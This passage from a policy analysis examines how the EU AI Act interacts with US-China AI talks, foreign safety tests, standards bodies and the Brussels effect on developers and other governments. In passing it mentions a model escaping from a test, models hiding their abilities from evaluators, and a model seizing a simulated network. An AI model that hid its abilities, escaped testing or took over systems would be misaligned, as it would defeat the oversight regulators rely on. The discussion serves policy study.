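The American midterm elections in November slightly improved the EU's chances of securing a global pact. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the Commission renewed its push, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance, though it would take time. Virkkunen said Brussels was pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the UN, because incidents such as the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

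Støre would also like the G7 and G20 to be more involved because they are smaller and more focused than the UN. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, and Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block or dilute any text until January 2029.

A successful negotiation could also make the Act's wider scope harder to defend, even without displacing the Act. Suppose Washington agrees in 2029 to common rules, on condition that they cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and only catastrophic risks, as American laws do. Developers would then ask why Europe still had separate duties for smaller models and for harm to fundamental rights. The Commission could keep those duties, since a minimum standard doesn't normally forbid stricter rules. But it would have to defend them against companies that could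 point to an international standard, and probably against some EU member states.

### A deal between Washington and Beijing

Europe takes part in most of these discussions, but not in the dialogue between the United States and China. Officials from the two countries met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that they also discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns.

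After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that week, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. The two governments agreed to talk but announced no common tests or limits on models.

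Trump agreed to this within days of rejecting the "globalist scheme" at the UN. He seems to object to giving many governments a say over American AI, but much less to bargaining with the one government whose companies compete with American ones.

An incident channel alone would change little for the Act, but it could mean that Chinese officials learn of an accident at a company that sells in Europe before the Commission does. If an American model escaped from a test and did no lasting damage, the developer might have no duty to report it to the AI Office. The US government might still tell the Chinese government, to prevent a misunderstanding about who was attacking whom.

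A deal about the models themselves would matter far more. Suppose that in 2029 the two governments agree that neither will allow the release of a model that can design new pathogens until its own experts have cleared it. Larkfield sends its latest model to the American government in March. Officials clear it in June, on condition that the company removes most of the biology functions for all customers worldwide. The AI Office gets the Model Report in August and finds nothing left to object to. If European biologists want the functions back, the Commission can't order Larkfield to restore them. The Act would still apply in full, but the American government would have made the most important safety decision.

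Secrecy could make this worse. If the Americans classified their test results, Larkfield would have to either break American secrecy law or leave the results out of the report it owes the AI Office. The Commission could threaten its European sales, but no company is likely to risk criminal charges at home to make that report complete.

Europeans might also lose their alternative to American models. Chinese companies supply many of the strong open-weight models. If Beijing promised to stop them from publishing the weights of their best models, a European hospital could keep the versions it had already downloaded but wouldn't get better ones. The Act gives the Commission no way to prevent that.

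There is a Cold War precedent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, many of which were based in Europe or threatened it. The Americans consulted their allies, but West European governments weren't parties to the treaty and had no vote when the United States left it in 2019. Even so, the treaty made Europe safer for about 30 years. An AI deal might do the same, and a German or Spanish government could reasonably welcome it even if it left the AI Office with less to do.

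An arrangement this strong doesn't look close. Each government would have to let the other check its most valuable companies or trust the other without checks, and so far they haven't agreed on a common name for their talks. It's still the most likely way for outsiders to sideline the Act, because it needs the consent of only two governments and they control most of the leading developers. The two would probably limit it to dangers they both fear, such as engineered diseases and attacks on critical infrastructure. They would have little reason to bargain over copyright or discrimination against European users, and American and Chinese companies would still have to answer to the Commission on those subjects.

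## Can the Act give effect to tests and standards made elsewhere?

Governments and testing bodies outside the EU can influence what the Act requires of the most capable models, but a European institution nearly always has to act first. No article lets a foreign certificate count as compliance for a general-purpose model. The Act does allow outside methods to be used in several ways, and one of them comes close to taking effect without action by a European institution.

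### The Code and the state of the art

The 2026 version of *Article 56* requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it encourages codes of practice, and DATUREX's *Recital 116* shows that the same applies to later revisions. The drafters of the first Code looked abroad. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes parallel work at the AI safety institutes, the G7 and the OECD, and adds that the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct inspired the Act itself. Still, the duty is weak, because the AI Office can consider a CAISI protocol and reject it.

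The Omnibus also made codes slightly weaker as a way of importing rules. Before July 2026 the Commission could approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU. Now it only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The European Parliament and Council say in a recital that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies. If the AI Office wrote a CAISI protocol into the Code, companies that signed the new version would have promised to use it, while Meta, which hasn't signed, could use another method and defend it. If the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, the Commission can lay down common rules, subject to a vote by a committee of national governments, and a foreign test written into those rules would bind every provider.

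The Act sets no date for revising the Code. Under Article 56(8), the AI Office is to encourage a review "as appropriate", particularly in light of emerging standards. The July 2025 text still applies. The first version took about eight months from public draft to final text, so at that pace a revision begun in January 2027 would be ready around September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within three months of each other, so a test could easily be out of date before it entered the Code.

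Article 55 offers a quicker way for outside tests to take effect. It requires providers to evaluate models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to the text reproduced by the compliance firm Holistic AI, and the Omnibus left that wording unchanged. Suppose that in 2028 UK AISI publishes a better test of whether a model can hide its abilities from evaluators, and every leading developer except Larkfield adopts it. The AI Office could conclude that Larkfield's older test no longer meets Article 55, which would change Larkfield's duties in Europe even though nobody in Brussels had formally adopted the British test. The AI Office would still have to decide that the new test was the state of the art, and Larkfield could dispute that in court. But the change would have started with an outside body, and the AI Office would find it awkward to defend a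 test that the rest of the industry had abandoned.

### How an international standard becomes European

A harmonised standard would give a provider more protection than the Code. Under Articles 40 and 55(2), a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, so the Commission would have to show that the provider had broken the Act anyway. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the same rule for all general-purpose models. Only European standards have this effect, so an ISO certificate alone does not create the presumption.

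International standards often become European ones, though. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have long-standing agreements with the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which can adopt an international text unchanged. The Commission then checks the standard against the law, and the presumption begins when it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. The process can take years. ISO published the current version of its quality standard for makers of medical devices in March 2016. CEN adopted the text and added annexes matching its clauses to EU law, but the standard has created a presumption under the current medical device regulation only since January 2022.

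The EU keeps tight control of the process. Britain's national standards body still belongs to CEN and CENELEC, but since 2023 only national bodies from the EU and the wider European Economic Area may take decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. The Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law and interprets them itself. An ISO text adopted through this process may have been first drafted outside Europe, but a later ISO revision changes nothing in Europe until CEN and the Commission have acted on it.

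For general-purpose models, the process has hardly begun. No harmonised standard for them exists, and the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 concerned high-risk systems. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) lists the subjects the two bodies are working on, such as data governance and human oversight, which come from the high-risk chapter. Even those standards were "still nowhere to be seen" after the August 2026 deadline had passed, according to Slaughter and May. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to request more standards, again for high-risk systems.

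If a standard for AI models took only as long as the high-risk standards have taken so far, about 39 months, one requested in January 2027 would not be ready before April 2030. Meanwhile, companies can use international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, or the risk framework from NIST. Chambers regards these as useful for compliance, but none as sufficient alone. That seems right, especially for the most capable models, because a company with excellent management procedures can still have a model that helps people make nerve gas.

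### Changing the threshold

The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act under Article 51(3). In a Q&A, it says it could adjust the figure or add other thresholds as the state of the art develops.

Suppose the Commission wants to raise the threshold to 10^26 to match the American laws, and notifies Parliament and the national governments on 1 March 2028. Either can block the change by objecting before 1 June, or before 1 September if one of them extends the period. If neither objects, Wren, Larkfield's smaller model, leaves the top tier, at least until Larkfield's extra training takes it past the new threshold or the Commission designates it individually. Article 51(3) ties changes to technological developments, so the Commission would have to argue that 10^25 no longer picks out the most advanced models, which gets easier to argue every year. It couldn't justify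 the change just by pointing out that California uses a different number.

Article 51(3) also lets the Commission supplement benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. The Commission could make a British test part of the definition of a top-tier model, for example by presuming that any model that completes all 32 steps of UK AISI's simulated network attack has high-impact capabilities. The delegated act would probably have to name a fixed version of the test. If UK AISI later made the network harder, the European definition would stay the same until the Commission amended it, and the amendment would be open to objections for another three months.

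### What a British or American report is worth

Suppose Larkfield strengthens Tern's refusals after UK AISI's tests and attaches UK AISI's report to its Model Report. Under the Code, signatories should, with some exceptions, have qualified independent evaluators test a model alongside their own staff. UK AISI has the expertise and no financial stake in Larkfield, so Larkfield could use the report to meet this expectation. A CAISI report could serve the same purpose if Larkfield were allowed to share it.

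The Commission doesn't have to accept either report. Even full adherence to the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so one test carried out under it can't be. A company outside the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. But the Commission can't ignore a report, because EU courts expect it to examine relevant evidence carefully and give reasons for its decisions. If it fined Larkfield for poor cybersecurity testing without mentioning the British results, Larkfield would have good grounds for appeal.

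A detailed British report could also make a compulsory evaluation less likely by filling gaps in Larkfield's own answers. The AI Office could still order tests to investigate systemic risks, even if those answers were complete.

The British report covers only what UK AISI chose to test, so Larkfield would still have to assess other risks, such as large-scale manipulation of people, and decide whether the hacking risk was acceptable after its repairs. If UK AISI hadn't retested the model after those repairs, the report would describe a version of Tern that no customer would use.

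The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, according to its *Article 92* page, and can request access to the model through APIs (connections that let software query the model) or other technical means, including source code. The experts don't have to come from the Scientific Panel, but they must meet the same criteria for expertise and independence. Panel members can't be employed by a provider or have a contract with one, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported. A UK AISI researcher might qualify, although the institute's agreements with developers could count against them. If one were appointed, the evaluation would rely on British expertise, but the Commission would have demanded the access and would be responsible for the conclusions.

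### Why Article 39 doesn't reach these models

Article 39 looks like the obvious route for foreign testers because it allows the EU to authorise assessment bodies from countries with which it has an agreement (European Commission, *Article 39*). Under a recital reproduced by Springlex, an online edition of EU laws, the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements with countries outside the EU.

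But the article is in the chapter on high-risk systems, and it allows foreign bodies to do the work of "notified bodies", the organisations that check whether such systems meet that chapter's requirements. Providers of general-purpose models don't go through this kind of check, so a foreign body would have no check to perform. At most, an approved American body could assess a high-risk product built on Tern, such as a face recognition system, but could not certify Tern itself.

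Lawmakers could have used the Omnibus to extend recognition to models, but they didn't. They did add an equivalence clause, Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, but only for high-risk systems and only where another EU law gives the same protection.

### How aviation does it

Europe and the United States rely on each other's safety checks in aviation. When Boeing develops an airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines it and issues a type certificate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must also approve the airliner, but under an agreement signed in 2008, it accepts the FAA's findings on most points and looks closely at features that are new, unusual or subject to different European rules. The FAA does the same for Airbus. For some standard equipment, each side accepts the other's approval without further review.

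This took decades to set up. The Chicago Convention of 1944 gave countries common minimum standards, and European authorities later modelled much of their airliner code on the American one. The EU also needed an agency that could certify aircraft, and EASA started work in 2003. The agreement took effect in 2011. Each side can check how the other applies the rules. For repair stations, the agreement covered only EU countries on an agreed list, and others joined after an assessment. A clause in EU aviation law also lets EASA accept foreign certificates when an international agreement provides for it.

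EASA kept the right to disagree with the FAA, and it needed that right with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 and EASA approved it the same month. Two of them crashed within five months of each other, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. EASA suspended flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. It then reviewed the design itself, ran its own test flights, and allowed the aircraft back in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. Relying on the FAA had let a fatal design flaw into Europe, but it didn't oblige EASA to accept the FAA's judgement of the fix.

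AI has very little of this. Most basically, it has no equivalent of a type certificate. UK AISI and CAISI measure what a model can do, but neither declares it fit for sale. AI also has no common code of requirements, because Article 55 doesn't set a level of acceptable risk and the American state laws cover only catastrophes. Only the EU has legal power to make a developer submit to a regulator's tests. The FRONTIER Act would give the US federal government some powers of this kind, and its verifiers, unlike UK AISI and CAISI, would reach a verdict, though not by the EU's criteria.

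The joint exercises in the international network of safety institutes are the closest thing to mutual audits, but they involve much less than letting a foreign regulator inspect how an institute works. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models also has no clause like the one in aviation law, so formal recognition would require amending the Act or signing a treaty.

Agreements between strong regulators with similar rules can also take a long time to work. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. They didn't begin doing so until 2017, and the United States took until 2019 to approve the inspectorates of every member state.

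### How much to rely on others

Slaughter and May's lawyers fear that the Act could end up "downstream" of outside testing schemes. They think independent tests before release could have greater force than the Act's rules, which mostly leave testing to the provider. Among the proposals they cite is one from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body similar to FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under federal oversight. If American law required a pass from such a body before release, a model that failed would never reach Europe, and the AI Office would have no decision to make. The Act can't prevent that, whether or not it recognises the body's tests.

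For models that do reach Europe, there's a good case for using other bodies' test results. The AI Office has about four safety staff for each leading developer. Repeating tests also carries some risk, since each test requires running a model without safeguards, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. If UK AISI has already spent weeks finding out how well a model hacks, the AI Office could better spend its time on risks that neither the UK nor the US examines.

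The AI Office can use tests made elsewhere without becoming subsidiary if it borrows the measurements and makes its own judgments. If UK AISI reported that Tern took control of a network in 9 runs out of 10, that would be a fact about the model, and the AI Office could use it as it would a figure from a university laboratory. Whether Larkfield's safeguards are good enough for customers in Europe is a decision under Article 55, and the AI Office would give up much of its role if it adopted a foreign body's answer.

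This division works only if the AI Office can tell when a measurement is wrong. EASA could reject the FAA's judgment on the 737 MAX because it employs several hundred people, including engineers and test pilots who could check the aircraft. The AI Office's safety unit would need its own access to the model to repeat at least a sample of the tests it borrows. It would need that access anyway, because the borrowed results might not arrive. If the AI Office had planned to use British tests of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it would have received nothing, because Anthropic hadn't given UK AISI the model either.

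## Do developers follow the Act outside Europe?

The Act can also influence rules and practice outside Europe. OpenAI publishes one safety document for both the Act and California's law, and Anthropic does something similar, but much of the content predates the Act. Governments outside the EU have adopted the Act's vocabulary far more readily than its duties on model developers.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* quotes her definition, "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets". On her account, companies obey European rules to keep their European customers, and some then find it cheaper to obey the same rules everywhere, so the EU doesn't have to persuade foreign governments. For example, the EU required new phones to have a USB-C port from the end of 2024. Apple had opposed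 the rule and kept its own connector for 11 years, but it switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023.

Governments can also copy EU law, as many did with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Scholars call this a de jure Brussels effect and call what Apple did a de facto one. Either can happen without the other. Larkfield could follow the Code of Practice in Texas without Texas passing any law, and Chile could copy the Act without any developer changing how it trains a model.

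### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's first condition is a large market, since a company will put up with strict rules to keep selling in one. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argue in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that the market's absolute size affects whether a company stays, while its share of the company's sales affects whether the company offers the European version of its product elsewhere. The EU market has been large enough to keep the leading American developers selling there. But these companies probably earn more at home, which gives them less reason to design a model for Americans around European rules.

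The regulator also needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish companies that break them. The EU wrote binding rules for general-purpose models early, but the AI Office is short of staff and hasn't announced any fines under them. Companies that doubt the Office will enforce the rules have less reason to follow them, in Europe or elsewhere.

The next condition is that the EU's rules are the strictest, so that a company that follows them also meets the requirements everywhere else. The Act is stricter than the American state laws in most respects, but not on models used only inside the company or on some reporting deadlines. A developer that wants a single worldwide policy therefore has to combine requirements from several laws.

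The rules must also apply to something that can't move away. Investors can move money out of Europe to escape a tax, but toy makers can't escape European toy rules this way because their customers live there. Because the Act applies to sales in the EU, Larkfield couldn't escape it by moving its offices. It could still keep its strongest model off general sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos for its own reasons. Siegmann and Anderljung also ask whether customers will put up with the effects of the rules. A programmer tired of a model's refusals can download an open-weight model instead.

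Finally, making one version for Europe and another for everyone else has to be expensive. This is the most disputed condition for AI, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. Christoph, one of the writers it cites, argues that the GDPR spread because companies had to rebuild their data systems and didn't want to run two. Christoph says AI rules mostly require documents, so a developer can give Europeans the full set and everyone else the legal minimum, but makes an exception for frontier models, where the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda, also cited, argues that the Code's safety measures all apply to the model, so customising the model for each market would cost too much and the Code becomes a global baseline for its signatories.

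Both arguments are partly right, because the cost of splitting depends on the measure. The table shows this for Larkfield's model Tern.

| What Larkfield does under the Code | Could it do this for Europe only? |
|---|---|
| Tests Tern for dangerous abilities | Hardly. The results describe the same model everywhere |
| Protects Tern's parameters from theft | No. A copy stolen in Nevada works in Europe too |
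| Trains Tern to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining a second version of the model |
| Filters Tern's answers with a separate program | Yes, according to the customer's country |
| Sends a Model Report to the AI Office | Yes. No other government has a right to it under the Code |

Companies can easily vary filters by region, since they routinely restrict services by country. Testing and security measures are therefore the most likely to benefit people outside Europe.

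### A law written like a product-safety rule

The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu accept that market conditions favour some spread of the Act, especially for general-purpose models, because many smaller companies build on models from a few large providers. But they think the law's form limits what it can achieve. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power over the single market and modelled it on product safety rules. Such rules treat risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, which works for a faulty toaster but much less well for discrimination or for small intrusions that do serious damage only in combination.

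A country that protects such rights directly may therefore require more than the Act does, and a company that complies with the Act would still have to meet those extra requirements. Almada and Radu also worry that governments copying the Act would copy its weak protection of rights, and that people might assume a product meeting European rules was safe in every respect.

The objection is weaker for the most dangerous models. Helping someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid is close to the kind of danger that product-safety law was made for, and the American laws address even fewer of Almada and Radu's concerns. In a chapter published later, in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, Almada (2025) still expects the Act to have "a limited reach as a global standard".

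### Predictions from 2022

When Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in August 2022, the Commission's draft had no special rules for general-purpose models, though they foresaw that lawmakers might add some. They expected companies to apply some of the high-risk rules worldwide, for example to medical devices and software that manages workers. Nobody can properly check that prediction yet, because the Omnibus postponed those rules. Siegmann and Anderljung were more cautious about what they called foundation models, but thought developers might comply worldwide if the rules forced fundamental changes to the models.

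They thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because the United States probably wouldn't pass stricter laws than the EU. Congress still hasn't, but the Commerce Department got a similar result without a new law. After the department's June letter, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards for users everywhere. This is the clearest case so far of one government's demand altering a frontier model worldwide. The change resulted from a threat to the company's access to foreign customers, not from the attraction of a market.

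Siegmann and Anderljung were more accurate about the American states. They thought Congress was unlikely to copy the EU but that California might, since its data protection law resembles the GDPR. California did pass a frontier law in 2025, but it set its own threshold and its own definition of harm. New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act then followed California's threshold rather than the EU's. Siegmann and Anderljung had also mentioned a possible "California effect" on federal law, for which there is so far better evidence than for a Brussels effect in Congress.

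They thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the Act because it had often borrowed from European law, but they noted that China was regulating some kinds of AI before the EU. Chinese rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, a year before the Act entered into force.

### Who signed the Code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, aren't on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. xAI called the Code's copyright provisions an overreach.

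Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that hadn't agreed to let federal officials review its models. Its refusal to sign the Code may therefore reflect a general dislike of outside review as much as an objection to European law.

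Signing the EU's code of practice is weak evidence of a Brussels effect because companies had other reasons to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Anthropic said it was signing because the Code advanced principles it had long championed, which suggests that the company expected to change little.

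### One document for two laws

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet several legal requirements at once. It serves as the framework that California requires and as the public summary of the one the Code requires. Its contents come from at least three places.

- The Code supplied the four risk categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's description of cyber risk follows the Code's almost word for word.
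- California's law supplied the casualty and damage figures that define a catastrophe, and the passage on internal use.
- OpenAI supplied most of the danger levels for weapons and hacking. A model reaches tier 2 for biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI had already used that definition in its voluntary Preparedness Framework of April 2025.

OpenAI tests for much the same dangerous abilities in biology as it did three months before the EU published the final Code. It still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own decisions and says its practices sometimes go further than the law requires.

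Anthropic published its compliance framework on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). That was 13 days before California's law, SB 53, took effect and more than four months after the EU duties began. Anthropic says the framework is for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". The timing suggests that SB 53 prompted the framework, but the framework also covers harmful manipulation, which the Code requires and SB 53 doesn't.

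### Models withheld from Europe

A company that withholds a product from Europe shows that it can treat Europe separately, which counts against a Brussels effect. Meta said in July 2024 that it wouldn't release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed unpredictable regulation, but its main complaint was about how the GDPR applied to training on Europeans' data. Its licence for Llama 3.2 that September barred people living in the EU and companies based there from using the multimodal versions directly, though they could still use products from elsewhere that contained them.

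Apple delayed its AI features for iPhones in the EU the same summer and blamed the Digital Markets Act. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, it left out the EU, but also Britain and Switzerland, where the AI Act doesn't apply. Sora reached the EU about eleven weeks later.

All these decisions came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and neither Meta nor Apple named those duties as the main reason. They show that European rules in general can delay a release, but not what effect Article 55 has. The long waits for Mythos in 2026 were mainly due to Anthropic's caution about releasing it and the American restrictions. A developer keeping a frontier model out of Europe and blaming the cost of the Act's risk assessments would be much better evidence of Article 55's effect.

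### What the Act caused

Many of the practices in the Code are older than the Act, which became law in August 2024. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and according to OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, its Preparedness Framework also dates from 2023. Several developers had also let outsiders test their models before the Act became law. If the Act were repealed, these companies would probably still have safety frameworks, partly because California requires them.

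Apple's switch to USB-C is good evidence that EU rules can change products sold elsewhere. The company had resisted the change for years, no other large market required it, and Apple made the change everywhere shortly before the EU deadline. Comparable evidence for frontier models would be a practice that developers hadn't already adopted, that no American law required, and that they applied to customers outside Europe only once the EU duty began or was about to begin.

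Tests for harmful manipulation come closest to an example of developers following the Act outside Europe. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk from 2023 but dropped it from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The Code made manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must examine. Google DeepMind added it to its own framework in September 2025, Anthropic included it in December, and OpenAI brought it back in the document it published for regulators in May 2026. None of the state frontier laws requires developers to test for manipulation.

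The Act's effect may be small even for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three categories but not yet for this one, and it thinks monitoring after release often works better than testing before release. Google had studied manipulation for years and might have added the category without the Act.

The training data summaries the Act requires are weaker evidence, because a California law in force since January 2026 requires developers to publish something similar. The timing of xAI's framework is more suggestive. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and missed its own May deadline for the final version. Future of Life Institute (2025) dates the final version to 20 August, 18 days after the EU duties began. The duties may have led xAI to publish sooner, although it had already promised the document.

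Dates alone can mislead, because the first draft of the Code appeared in November 2024 and a developer could have changed its practices that winter in anticipation. Influence also runs both ways, since the Code's drafters had existing company policies to work from. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has since written a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), that draws mainly on the Code but also uses common elements of companies' own policies. A start-up in Singapore that filled in the template would be following the EU and, indirectly, Anthropic and OpenAI.

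In July 2025, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared companies' practices with the Code's safety measures, which provides a baseline. Anyone who repeats the exercise in 2027 can look for measures that companies adopted in between. Meta would be a good company to compare with the Code's signatories because it must obey the Act but hasn't signed the Code. Its July 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not manipulation. If the signatories now test for manipulation worldwide and Meta doesn't, the Code is a likely reason.

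### Governments that borrowed, and how much

Schwab and colleagues studied what twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, had done about general-purpose AI by 30 July 2026. They call these jurisdictions "AI middle powers" because none is home to a developer that has trained a model above California's threshold, which leaves out the United States and China. They read laws, guidance, strategies and proposals provision by provision and recorded rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had no rule.

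Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Eleven had provisions in all four, though only five had more than one in each. Only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments didn't define general-purpose AI. No jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on a model developer to evaluate its model.

That last result is the strongest evidence against a Brussels effect among governments, because evaluation is central to Article 55. The paper is a working draft, and some countries are still legislating. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for providers. But the term "general-purpose AI" has spread much more widely than the obligation to test it. Anton Leicht, a critic whose views Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks extraterritorial rules worked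 in the past partly because few people paid attention to them. Frontier AI gets a lot of attention, including from an American president who threatens tariffs.

South Korea's rules resemble the EU's more than most countries' do. Its AI law, passed in December 2024 and in force since 22 January 2026, singles out high-impact uses and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, much as the Act does. It also requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout the life of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold that California uses and the Biden administration used in 2023. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which would have little effect on Larkfield, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. The Korean duty concerns risk assessment for "systems", which may be why Schwab and colleagues don't count it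 as a binding duty to evaluate a model.

Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes AI research and use. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but the law sets no fines. Siegmann and Anderljung expected countries that trade heavily with the EU to be the most likely to copy the Act. Japan and South Korea both have free trade agreements with the EU, but only South Korea passed a law that resembles the Act.

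Chile's bill is closer to outright copying, according to Privacy Laws & Business, but it most clearly follows the Act's sorting of AI uses by risk, not its rules for frontier models. The Elcano Royal Institute reports that India takes inspiration from the Act's risk-based approach, while some civil society groups in South Africa warn against following European digital rules uncritically.

CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* collects explanations for why so few governments have copied the Act. Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin blames its complexity, since it combines product audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one law that even EU lawyers find hard to follow. Almada and Radu point out that the EU moved ahead of international efforts such as the G7's Hiroshima process. A government could copy only the model rules, which are a small part of the Act, but it would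 also need something like the AI Office to enforce them.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, finds that the Act's influence abroad fits the theory of "experimentalist governance" better than the Brussels effect. In experimentalist governance, governments share a broad aim, try different ways of reaching it and revise their rules as they learn from one another. South Korea's mix of European duties and an American threshold fits this theory well. So does Japan's leadership of the 2023 Hiroshima process, which the EU then drew on.
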